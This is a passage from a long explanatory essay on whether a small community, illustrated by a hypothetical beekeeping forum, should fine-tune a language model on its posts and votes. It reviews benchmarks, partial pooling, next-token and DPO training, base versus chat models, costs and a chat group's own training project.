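Lin and Wei's CommunityBench uses real communities, with 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit forums. GPT-4o summarised each community's popular posts and discussions into a profile of its shared values and style of talking. With the profile in the prompt, 17 models had to choose the comment the community preferred, predict how its preferences divided, write a reply in its style, or identify which community a set of preferences came from.

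The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did poorly at choosing the preferred comment. The best, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 per cent of the time, with four options on average. Newer models may do better. Many of the models seemed to recognise communities by topic more than by values. When DeepSeek-V3 couldn't see how a community's preferences were distributed, it was still 94 per cent as accurate at identifying the community as when it could.

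Accuracy was high for popular communities and lower for small ones, which Lin and Wei connect to how much data each community has. These models had no training on the individual communities beyond what their pre-training happened to contain, so a forum of 1,000 beekeepers has a reason to train its own model. But a small forum also has less data to train on, which may limit how well its model works.

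To test whether community training helps to model individuals, they then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the communities' preferences and had it predict people's answers in international social surveys. It was consistently more accurate than a model given each respondent's demographic details in its prompt. In most subject areas it was also more accurate than a model prompted with past statements from other people with the same demographics, although those statements worked better on social inequality.

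This experiment can't show that community training beats personal training, because the individual side of the comparison used prompting rather than fine-tuning on a respondent's own writing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also a chat model, and a base model might respond differently to the same data.

Demographic labels are a weak baseline. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), models fine-tuned to predict how individuals rate texts did better with an identifier for each rater, which let them learn from that person's earlier ratings, than with the rater's demographic details. What they learned about demographic groups didn't carry over to new people. In terms of the calculation, t² is still large among people of the same age and gender. A forum that people join for a shared practice may do better, but only on questions connected to the practice. Lin and Wei found that predictions based on one group identity,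 such as religion, agreed less than half the time with predictions based on a person's full profile. The beekeeping forum's average may help predict Ines's views on queen bees but be of very little use for predicting her views on taxes.

A clean test would fine-tune copies of one base model, one on a community's writing and each of the others on a single member's, then compare how well they predict the members' stances on unseen questions. Nobody appears to have run this test. The closest experiment is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained on preferences instead of prose.

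In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot answers, giving about 46 ratings each. Kirk and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on everyone's ratings together. They trained a second copy that also used a short code learned for each person. Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of the participants returned and talked to both models without knowing which was which. They also talked to the untuned model and to one with a description of them in its prompt.

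People rated the model trained on pooled data 4.3 points out of 100 higher than the untuned model, and adding the personal codes raised ratings by another 1.5. When participants ranked the models after whole conversations, the difference between pooled and personalised training was too small to distinguish from chance. The prompted model came last, though largely because its answers were shorter. The advantage of fine-tuning was no different in the two conversations, out of four, that were about the participant's values or a controversial subject.

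A small improvement from complete to partial pooling is roughly what the calculation gives for a short record, where the error falls from 0.05 to 0.04. But the experiment pooled a sample of people from around the world, not a community with its own norms. It also had no purely personal model, because the personalised model was a form of partial pooling that built each person's code from components shared by everyone. Both versions started from a chat model, and people rated how much they liked a conversation, not whether the model held their views. The fine-tuned models also wrote longer answers, which people tended to prefer. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage more than the personalised model's, so the unadjusted ratings may understate what the personal codes contributed.

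*SimGuide* (2026) compares group adapters directly with private ones. Three group adapters, for work, family and health, beat ten private adapters by 0.027 on a measure of word overlap, while a single adapter for everybody barely improved on the untrained model. However, the ten users were synthetic and the task was planning, so the result is little evidence about anyone's values.

*Whose Values?* (2025) comes closer to measuring values. Its participants judged which values they saw expressed in social media posts, though seeing a value in a post is not the same as holding it. Different people's judgements correlated at only 0.20. A GPT model fine-tuned on posts where people agreed reached a correlation of 0.29 with individual judgements, and a method that combined general predictions with some of the person's own ratings reached 0.33. As the calculation predicts, the shared part did well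 and the mixture did a little better.

### Gârbacea's case against aggregation

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) criticizes pooling for serving individuals poorly, an outcome Gârbacea calls "preference mediocrity". Developers average the preferences of a few thousand annotators into a single score, treating disagreement as noise, and use that score to train a model for billions of people. If 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct and serves the 40 per cent badly. Where preferences form separate clusters, the average can fall between them, so the model suits an average user who may not exist.

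Part of this argument is about averaging over the wrong people. Most annotators are English-speaking, Western and educated, and the beekeepers may not resemble them. If the forum's mean differs from everyone's mean by g, the universal average has an error of g² + t² for a forum member. With g = 0.5, that error is 0.30, while the forum's own mean has an error of 0.05. This is a strong objection to using one average for everyone, but it doesn't apply to a community average, because training on the forum removes the g² term.

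The size of g will depend on the forum and the question. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise highly upvoted comments in 15 Reddit communities. Their best classifier ranked a popular comment above an unpopular one 74 per cent of the time when trained separately for each community, and 73 per cent when trained on all of them together. For a simpler classifier, the figures were 69 and 65 per cent. The local advantage is small, but the local classifiers had only about a fifteenth of the data, so the relevance of that data more than made up for the smaller quantity.

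A model trained on a forum can also follow the majority or land in the gap between clusters of opinion. If 600 beekeepers want chemical treatment and 400 don't, a model trained to give the preferred answer fails the 400, as a global model would. Training on a community's data instead of the whole world's makes these failures less common only to the extent that its members agree. Whether the model follows the majority or shows the division also depends on the aggregation rule, which somebody has to choose.

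Gârbacea also observes that preferences change with context, expertise and mood. A fixed community average can't follow these changes, but they also make it harder to learn from one person's record. In the calculation, they raise s², and if s² goes from 1 to 4, the break-even point moves from 20 statements to 80. Gârbacea argues that unstable preferences call for better modelling. That may be right, but until a better model exists, instability favours pooling.

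The essay describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses. Training on personal data alone would not achieve this. With five statements from each person, it would cut the dissenter's error from 0.36 under the community mean to 0.20, but raise the average member's from 0.05 to 0.20. Partial pooling comes very close to a Pareto improvement, because it cuts the dissenter's error to 0.24 and raises error by only 0.008 even for a member exactly at the mean.

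Gârbacea also proposes roughly this kind of partial pooling. In response to the objection that individuals have too little data, Gârbacea suggests well-chosen questions, existing opinion surveys and meta-learning, which trains a model on many users so that it adapts quickly to a new one. The target is still the individual, as for Gwern's guardian angels, but much of the evidence comes from the group because surveys and meta-learning both rely on other people's data.

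The essay also makes a weaker claim about values than its title suggests. It calls personalisation clearly appropriate for style, tone and length, but recommends safeguards on value-laden topics and no personalisation of facts. The calculation supports a similar division for a different reason. Every message Ines sends is a sample of her style, including all 300 about the honey extractor, so n for style is in the hundreds and a model of her style hardly needs the forum's data. For her stance on mites, n may be one, so a model would have to rely mostly on other members' answers.

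## Training on what members write

The other members' answers are in the forum's archive, mixed in with sales notices, jokes and talk about the weather. The beekeepers have to choose sources, filter them, decide how much weight to give each one and format the text. Then they train the model and check it. Suppose the filtered archive holds 160,000 posts averaging 100 tokens each, or 16 million tokens in total.

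### Choosing and weighting the text

In 2022, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users discuss how to do the most good with limited money and time, asked the others what text a model of their community should train on. The plan was to fine-tune GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Forum posts above a vote threshold would supply 60 per cent of the text, with newer and more popular posts more likely to be included. The rest would come from five books, the websites of the movement's organisations and several blogs, in proportions that were mostly undecided.

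One commenter doubted that votes show what a community believes, since readers may vote down a post because it challenges them. The same commenter proposed a formula that corrected each post's votes for bias. When the organiser asked how to calculate the bias, the answer was to average the estimates of editors and experienced users, which would have handed much of the weighting to them. (Votes can also be a training signal in their own right, and Goyal and colleagues found that models trained on them recognised valued comments better than prompted models did.)

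Favouring new posts also leaves out much of what members agree on because, as the same commenter pointed out, people don't repost their fundamental principles. The beekeepers may all agree that a sick colony must never be sold, but nobody has argued about it since 2015. A corpus tilted towards recent posts would mostly cover the questions that still divide them.

Another candidate for the training data was a long Harry Potter fan novel popular with some members. A commenter worried that the model might recommend Transfiguration as a cure for Alzheimer's and learn from characters who are malevolent or cynical about humanity. Someone else suggested adding classic works of moral philosophy if the model was meant to copy an idealised version of the community rather than the community itself. The organiser wanted a description of the community as it was. The beekeepers have to make the same choice,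 because a faithful description of a forum includes its bad habits.

I put most weight on a different objection, that the plan specified the input in detail but not what output would count as success. Nobody could tell whether text from one charity's blog would shift the model more than the same amount from another's. The beekeepers can avoid this by writing their fifty questions about chemical treatment before choosing any text, then comparing a few mixtures in short training runs.

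Whoever sets the mixture also has to compare each source's share with its size. If the forum's beginners' handbook has 100,000 tokens and makes up 10 per cent of a 40-million-token training run, the model will go through the handbook 40 times and the posts only about twice. It will probably memorise the handbook word for word.

According to *joyoptimizer's shortform*, the organiser built a first version called GPT-EA-Forum-v1 and planned to include comments and more posts in the next. joyoptimizer asked readers for test prompts only once this first version was ready.

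Filtering also changes the mixture. Members often quote a post before they argue with it, so unless the beekeepers remove quotations, a widely disliked post will appear many times in the training text. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, trained models on tweets from six communities concerned with diet and body image. After removing links, hashtags and emojis, they kept up to 10,000 tweets per community, choosing those that another language model predicted best. This removes garbled text, but probably also tweets by people who write in dialect or in a second language.

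### What next-token training rewards

The simplest way to train on the archive is to carry on with the pre-training objective. For a text of N tokens, training minimises

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the summed loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss has no separate term for values. If a member replies to a newcomer, "Never treat in your first year, and stop asking us every April," training on that reply makes the model more likely to produce the opinion, the irritated tone and the mention of April.

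Most of the reduction in loss comes from things other than the stance. In a post of 100 tokens, one word, "never", might express the writer's position. If training doubles that word's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the summed loss falls by log 2, or 0.69. If it also makes each of the other 99 tokens 5 per cent more probable, the loss falls by a further 4.8, seven times as much. The example somewhat understates the role of values, because a writer's position also affects which reasons and products come next. Still, a model can reduce its loss a great deal by learning beekeepers' writing style before it learns their views.

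Where the members disagree, this objective preserves the disagreement. Suppose that at some point in a discussion, 60 per cent of posts go on to recommend treatment and 40 per cent advise against it. If the model gives treatment a probability of p, its average loss at that point is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.6. A perfectly trained model would therefore recommend treatment in 60 per cent of its replies. This is the share of posts, however, and a member who has written 5,000 posts counts for far more in it than one who has written five.

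The formula also conditions each token on the earlier ones, so what the model learns depends a good deal on how the posts are formatted. If the beekeepers train on isolated posts, a reply such as "Absolutely not" teaches the model nothing about mites, so each post should come with the one it answers. If they leave the authors' names in, the model can learn that Ines and her neighbour answer the same question differently. That would be a rough form of partial pooling, but it would also make Ines easy to impersonate.

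### Raw posts or questions and answers

A model trained on raw threads is good at continuing threads, but newcomers want answers to questions. He, Chu and colleagues (2024) note in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* that earlier models trained directly on communities' posts struggled with structured questions such as multiple choice, and that raw posts contain a lot of noise and off-topic chat. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the posts as questions and answers before training.

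They used five political forums and three diet forums on Reddit, with posts from 2019 to 2022. Software grouped the posts by topic and drew samples of 50 posts per forum on the same topic. GPT-4o received the samples from all the forums together and wrote three open questions meant to divide the forums, with a short answer for each forum. It also wrote two multiple-choice questions, which served as the test. They instructed it to rely only on the posts, not on prior knowledge of the forums. The whole process cost about $2 for politics and $5 for diet.

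It produced 234 to 303 question-and-answer pairs for each political forum and 870 to 1,032 for each diet forum. These training sets are very small compared with the archives. The 303 pairs for r/Conservative came from about 5,000 posts, or 0.2 per cent of the 2.4 million that He and colleagues had collected.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5, both chat models, on each forum's pairs. The table gives the percentage of test questions on topics left out of training for which a model's answer matched the one GPT-4o predicted the forum would give. Guessing would score 25%.

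| Model and domain | 300 posts in the prompt | Fine-tuned | Forum named in the prompt | Fine-tuned and named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, politics | 20.2 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1, diet | 27.3 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5, politics | 50.1 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| GPT-3.5, diet | 58.6 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 62.6 |

Fine-tuning worked much better than filling the prompt with posts, although Llama often responded to the long prompts with irrelevant text, so its figures in that column are weak evidence about prompting in general. Naming the forum in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning. Both models had evidently learned a lot about these large forums in pre-training. Naming the forum is unlikely to work for a forum of 1,000 beekeepers that hardly appears in pre-training data, so the model would have to learn more from fine-tuning.

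The test is not very reliable. GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the answers counted as correct, so a model could score well by learning GPT-4o's idea of a conservative. When people who knew the subject answered 10 or 20 of the questions by searching the forums, they agreed with GPT-4o between 50 and 75 per cent of the time. He and colleagues call this strong agreement for most forums, which seems generous. They also tried posting the questions to the forums, but moderators removed the posts and some forums banned their accounts. The beekeepers can test their model more easily because they can ask their own members.

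Conversion also discards the spread of opinion. Each question gets one answer per forum, so if 60 per cent of the sampled beekeepers favour treatment, the training set may contain only "Yes, treat." He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can exclude minorities within a group. The beekeepers could reduce the problem by asking for several answers to each question, in proportion to the number of posts supporting each one.

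As a compromise, Chu and colleagues paired each member's tweets, unaltered, with generic instructions such as "What would you tweet?" and trained Llama 3 on the pairs. An annotator who knew these communities compared 300 of the trained model's tweets with tweets from a model without this training that had 250 real examples in its prompt, and preferred the trained model's in 248 cases. But the annotator judged vocabulary, themes and capitalization more than opinions.

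Neither team trained the same model on raw posts for comparison, so we don't know how much the conversion helps. The beekeepers could train first on the full archive as raw threads, to teach the model the range of views and the reasons for them, and then on a few hundred converted pairs, to teach it to answer a newcomer directly.

### Starting from a base model or a chat model

A base model has already trained on text like raw threads, whereas a chat model has an assistant's manner that the beekeepers would have to train away. Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models less human-like, which is one reason to avoid a chat model. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific one, based on comparing three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economics questions from an American opinion survey.

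In one task, the model repeatedly answered as a participant, and the researchers counted its answers. In the other, it directly estimated what percentage of people gave each answer. The error measures how far the model's percentages were from the real ones, with larger penalties for answers further along the scale. When the largest Olmo 3 model answered as participants, the base version had an error of 0.44 and the post-trained version 0.64, which is worse than the 0.58 from assuming that every answer is equally popular. The post-trained version was better at estimating the percentages, with an error of 0.35 compared with 0.46 for the base version. Post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while base models shrank them to about 70 per cent of their real size.

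A forum might want either ability. If a hundred newcomers ask whether to treat, a good emulator will tell about sixty of them to treat and forty not to, whereas a good estimator could tell each of them that most members treat and a large minority refuse. Grief-Albert and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of these models, so their result applies only to the models a forum would start from.

The evidence is mixed on whether base models are more capable than their post-trained versions. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) reports that base models generally know more about specialised domains than their chat versions. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that base models did better on a medical calculation test and on some mathematics, although the mathematical advantage disappeared when the prompt contained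 worked examples. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of statistical distributions, instruction-tuned models matched or beat base models in every family, which fits with post-trained models being the better estimators.

*Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, describes the closest thing to a direct test of starting from a base model versus an instruction-tuned one. Its developers continued pre-training both kinds of model, then fine-tuned them. The results were similar, or slightly better from the instruction-tuned model. However, the developers were measuring scientific and mathematical ability, where an assistant's manner does little harm. No comparable test seems to exist for a community's values.

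A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour's hives, a base model trained on the forum will write whatever would probably have come next in the thread. The beekeepers would have to add examples of good refusals to the training data, along with ordinary questions and answers. It may be possible to keep part of the original post-training. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scaled down the changes that instruction tuning had made to several models. The resulting models were better at learning tasks from examples in the prompt and somewhat worse at following instructions.

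The beekeepers can still get a base model in late 2026 if they accept a fairly small one. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2026) uses base checkpoints of Olmo 3, K2-Horizon and Apertus, and Grief-Albert and colleagues used Olmo 3 and Qwen3. Alibaba released Qwen3, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, and Swiss universities released Apertus, all under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and redistribute a model, including commercially. But companies don't release base versions of their frontier models, and Microsoft withheld the base version of its open model Phi-4 because of safety concerns.

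### Keeping old abilities and avoiding memorisation

An adapter should be enough for the forum. Full fine-tuning with the usual optimiser needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, more than one 80-gigabyte H100 processor holds. With an adapter, the frozen weights take up 16 gigabytes and everything else needs little memory. He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 both ways and kept whichever version had the lower validation loss. Full training took about 3 minutes on four H100s, and the adapter took 30 seconds on one. Their datasets were tiny, but the beekeepers' archive isn't large either. The rank-256 adapter that Thinking Machines describes has more than forty weights for every token in the archive.

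Whichever method they use, training only on forum text makes a model forget other things. *IKnow* (2025) describes how the ability to follow instructions fades during continued pre-training. Its remedy was to put the new text into a question-and-answer template, which improved accuracy on question answering, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The more common remedy, replay, mixes in general text of the kind the model trained on before:

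total loss = (1 − λ) × loss on forum text + λ × loss on general text

A larger λ protects more of the model's existing abilities but leaves less of the training for the forum. Chu and colleagues added 52,000 general instructions to at most 10,000 tweets, so at least 84 per cent of their examples had nothing to do with the community. *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption* (2025) compares a Taiwanese legal model trained on general instructions and then legal ones with a version trained on a shuffled mixture, which the researchers expected to reduce forgetting. If the beekeepers start from a base model, there is no instruction following to preserve, so their general text should be ordinary documents at first, with conversations added at the end.

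Memorisation is the opposite danger. Each further pass through a small archive lowers the loss on that archive, but eventually the loss on unseen text begins to rise. The legal model reached that limit after two passes. The beekeepers have to set aside validation text to find their limit, and they should hold back whole threads rather than random posts. Many random posts will have replies in the training set that quote them, so the model will seem to predict new text when it is repeating text it saw in training.

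Even a properly measured validation loss only shows how well the model predicts text, which is mostly a matter of style. The beekeepers also need to ask the model their fifty questions before and after training and compare its answers with the members' own.

### A chat group that trained its own model

IrregularChat, a community interested in cybersecurity, drones and military technology, has published a frank account of such a project. In its first attempt, it trained an adapter for Gemma 4 31B, a chat model from Google, on 4,178 examples. Training took 1 hour and 34 minutes on two Nvidia B200 processors. The text came from the group's wiki, its questions and answers, 145 manuals and reports, and AI-written summaries of news and discussions. Very little of it was members arguing in their own words, because the model was mainly meant to convey knowledge.

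Members soon noticed that the fine-tuned model answered their questions no better than the original Gemma. The group found several causes. About 60 per cent of the training examples asked for a summary of a named article and 29 per cent asked what a certain document contained, while only 2.7 per cent resembled a question a member might ask. The training code also computed the loss on the whole of each example, including a preamble of about 350 characters that was the same in every example, so much of the training went into predicting the preamble.

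The group fixed the code, rewrote the examples as 10,435 more natural ones, and enlarged the adapter. It then asked the original model and three retrained ones 25 questions based on its wiki. On an automatic keyword score from 0 to 3, the original got 2.88 and the retrained models got between 2.76 and 2.84. When asked how members log in, all four made up an answer, and none named Authentik, the system the group uses. The group had trained one of the three for eight passes over the data, with stronger adapter settings. That model predicted 92 per cent of the training tokens correctly but only 64 per cent of the held-out ones. A version trained for five passes predicted 69 per cent of the held-out tokens correctly. The eight-pass model also gave the most detailed account of the login procedure, with sample code and a false web address.

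The group then added a search step that put relevant wiki pages into the prompt. With this step, the original model and the five-pass version both named Authentik. IrregularChat concluded that fine-tuning had taught the model style and that facts have to come from retrieval.

Nobody asked these models a value question, so the project doesn't show whether training would transfer the beekeepers' stances. It does give the beekeepers a reason not to rely on training for facts. The legal dose of a mite treatment changes, and a model that has only partly learned it could recommend a dose that kills a colony. A search of the forum's handbook can supply the dose, and the training can focus on what members would advise and why.

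### What the training costs

Suppose the beekeepers add 4 million tokens of general text to their 16 million and go through the mixture twice, which makes 40 million training tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs

6 × 8 billion × 40 million ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 running a well-tuned job at 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 80 minutes, but small projects are rarely that efficient. Chu and colleagues made three passes over 62,000 examples in three hours on four H100s. If their examples averaged 100 tokens, each H100 processed about 1.55 million tokens an hour. At that speed, the beekeepers would need 26 hours on one H100.

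Training time depends mainly on the amount of text, so 1,000 personal models don't cost 1,000 times as much as one model trained on the whole forum. Dividing the same archive among the members gives each personal model an average of 16,000 forum tokens and leaves the total unchanged. The extra expense comes from starting each run, estimated at two minutes in the table. Rental prices vary, and the cost rises or falls in proportion to the $3 per processor-hour assumed in the table.

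| | One community model | 1,000 personal models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forum tokens per model | 16,000,000 | 16,000 |
| Training tokens in total | 40,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Hours of training | 26 | 26 |
| Hours of starting up | under 1 | 33 |
| Rent | about $80 | about $180 |
| Test answers to check | 250 | 250,000 |

If every member also contributed an archive of private messages as large as the ones ashitaorbis used, the personal models would have about 17 times as much text, and the rent would come to roughly $1,400, or $1.40 per member. IrregularChat's experience suggests that failed runs could easily multiply any of these figures, but a club that collects dues could still afford the computing.

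The larger demand is on people's time. To test a personal model, its owner has to answer the fifty questions herself, so that her answers can be compared with the model's. If this takes an hour, testing 1,000 personal models takes 1,000 hours. Testing the community model requires only a random sample of members. A hundred of them, giving an hour each, would be enough to estimate the share who favour treatment to within about ten percentage points.

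## Training on what members approve

Next-token training teaches the model to imitate every post in the beekeepers' archive, including those most members disliked. If one member had written 2,000 times that anyone who treats hives is a poisoner, the model would learn to repeat him even if the others had voted him down nearly every time. Votes can correct this, and can also identify posts that are rare but admired, such as the archive's only clear explanation of mite counts, written years ago by a retired inspector.

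Filtering the archive by votes trains the model on writing that members liked but not on writing they rejected, whereas preference pairs include both.

### From votes to preference pairs

In *COMPO* (2024 preprint; NAACL conference, 2025), Kumar, Park and colleagues built such pairs from Reddit. Raw vote counts favour early comments because more readers see them. Kumar and colleagues therefore counted one comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and still had at least twice as many votes.

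Suppose a newcomer asks the beekeepers whether to treat in the first year, and four members reply.

| Time of reply | Advice | Votes |
|---|---|---:|
| 9:00 | Treat, following the label | 12 |
| 11:00 | Count the mites, and treat only if there are too many | 31 |
| 14:00 | Never treat, and let weak colonies die | 5 |
| 16:00 | Ask the local bee inspector | 9 |

This thread yields only one pair. The 11:00 reply came after the 9:00 reply and has 2.6 times its votes, so counting first is the preferred answer and treating by the label is the rejected one. The 16:00 reply also came after a less popular one, but nine votes to five is a ratio of 1.8, which is too low to make a pair. The advice never to treat, which members liked least, therefore appears in no pair. The rule reduces the effect of timing but discards a lot of evidence about disapproval.

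Kumar and colleagues used only direct replies to questions and took at most five pairs of comments from each thread. They also dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. The resulting dataset, ComPRed, has 1,371,271 training pairs from 187 communities, ranging from 72,335 pairs for r/personalfinance to 153 for r/askastronomy.

### Direct preference optimisation

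The older way to use such pairs starts with a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and returns a score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps and train the language model on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))])

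Here p is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer, given the question, and p_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model made before this stage of training. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between the logarithms into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference.

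At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so the gap is zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose both replies are 100 tokens long, and training makes each token of the preferred reply 5 per cent more probable and each token of the rejected one 5 per cent less probable. The two logarithms become about 4.9 and −5.1, a gap of 10. With β = 0.1, the value that Kumar and colleagues used, the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.31. With β = 0.5, a gap of only 2 gives the same loss, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

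Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the model can also reduce it by making both less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

The formula comes from the older method. Reinforcement learning there maximises the reward r minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from the reference. The best possible model for that objective is

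p(answer) = p_ref(answer) × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r = β log(p/p_ref) + β log Z, so the model's own probabilities imply a score for every answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, says that people prefer the first of two answers with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Both answers respond to the same question, so Z cancels, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of what remains.

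DPO doesn't preserve disagreement the way next-token training does. Suppose the reference model recommends treatment half the time, and members prefer treatment in 60 per cent of the pairs that compare it with refusing treatment. The difference in reward is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of recommending treatment by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58, so the model would recommend it 98 per cent of the time. Training usually stops well short of the optimum but moves towards it. Rafailov and colleagues consider this an advantage when half of people believe a misconception, since nobody wants a model to repeat it in half its answers. On mite treatment, though, the same effect would nearly eliminate the minority's advice.

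### What the community's name adds

Kumar and colleagues wanted one model to serve many communities, so they put the community's name in front of every question. The model then learns p(answer | name, question), so the same two comments can rank in opposite orders under different names. They started from Llama 2 7B, trained an adapter on the preferred answers, and continued training it with DPO, once for each of five subject areas.

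Before this, they checked whether the name helps a reward model predict which comment in a pair had won. The first two percentage columns in the table give the reward model's accuracy, where guessing would score 50. The other two come from GPT-4, which read two generated answers and chose the one the community would upvote more.

| Domain | Training pairs | Accuracy without name | Accuracy with name | Named model beats unnamed | Wrong name beats right name |
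|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance | 232,306 | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Science | 160,854 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| History | 28,645 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Politics | 242,485 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 706,981 | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

Naming the community barely improved the reward models. It added eight correct predictions per thousand pairs in politics, and about eight in a test set of 714 pairs in history. Most of what these models learned about votes therefore doesn't depend on being told the community. Some of it is probably common to all of Reddit, such as a preference for clear answers. The model can also infer some of it from the question, because a question about gun laws or index funds often reveals where it was posted. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues found that naming the community helped less on questions whose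 community was easy to guess.

Accuracy on these pairs may also understate how much communities differ, because members of the same community wrote both comments and even the losing one usually fits there to some degree. A model writing its own answer can go wrong in more ways, which may be why the name made a larger difference to generated answers. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the right name with a random one from the same domain, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers in only 41 to 48 per cent of comparisons, depending on the domain. The model had evidently learned something specific to each name.

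Training on rejected answers seems to matter. When the model trained only on preferred answers, adding the community's name made almost no difference outside history, with win rates between 49.6 and 52.2 per cent. The model clearly tailored its answers only when training also included the comments that members had rejected.

Kumar and colleagues also had people judge the answers. They chose eight communities and had three annotators compare answers to about 30 questions from each, for 717 judgements in all. The annotators favoured the named model in 46.5 per cent of judgements and the unnamed one in 37.1 per cent, and called the rest ties. The largest difference was in r/Conservative, at 50.6 to 27.6 per cent, while the history communities gave mixed results. However, only 58 per cent of the annotators used the community at least occasionally, and newcomers prepared by browsing it for five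 or ten minutes. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and 14 per cent of the named model's answers were marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one of the three.

Some of the generated answers differ in the values they express. On an r/Conservative question about trustworthy news sources, the unnamed model's answer praised CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, while the named model's answer suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. On an r/AskALiberal question about racial profiling at airports, the unnamed model's answer called it pragmatic, while the named model's answer opposed searching people because of their race. But these are selected examples, and nobody measured the models' stances over a whole set of value questions.

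The beekeepers don't need the name if all their pairs come from one forum. It would be useful if a small forum with few votes pooled its pairs with those of other beekeeping forums, because the model could learn what the forums have in common and still keep some of their differences.

### Training compared with prompting

The beekeepers could skip training and describe their forum to a stronger model instead. The VASTU benchmark from Goyal and colleagues also tests how well a model given such a description can recognise what a community approves of. Half of the benchmark's 75,000 comments scored in the top 5 per cent for their community and half scored below the 70th percentile, and the model has to tell the two groups apart.

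The results are in AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of valued comments the model correctly labels as valued against the share of other comments it wrongly labels as valued, as the cut-off score is lowered. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen valued comment scores higher than a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on any single cut-off, so a value of 0.74 doesn't mean that 74 per cent of the labels are correct.

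| Method | Comment alone | With community description and parent comment |
|---|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT, trained for each community | 0.74 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.55 |

ModernBERT, an encoder that turns text into numbers for a classifier rather than generating text, did best. Both fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models also beat every prompted model. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score to 0.56, and showing it three labelled examples raised it only to 0.60. With the plainest prompts, the language models missed more than 80 per cent of the comments that communities had valued. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rated short or witty comments as low-effort and penalised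 swearing that nobody in the community minded.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prompted models, which only labelled comments high or low, while the encoder gave graded scores. With only labels, a model's ROC curve has a single point between the two corners, and its AUROC doesn't reflect degrees of confidence. A model that labelled 20 per cent of valued comments and 4 per cent of the others as high would have an AUROC of 0.58. The small fine-tuned models also gave labels, so this difference doesn't explain their lead over the prompted ones.

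A larger objection is that the prompted models saw at most three examples, while each community's training set had up to 4,000. VASTU shows that thousands of past votes contain information that a short description doesn't, but it doesn't show whether training a model on that information works better than putting it in a long prompt. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested. For now, the beekeepers have good reason to train on their votes, especially since a 4-billion-parameter model is cheap to run.

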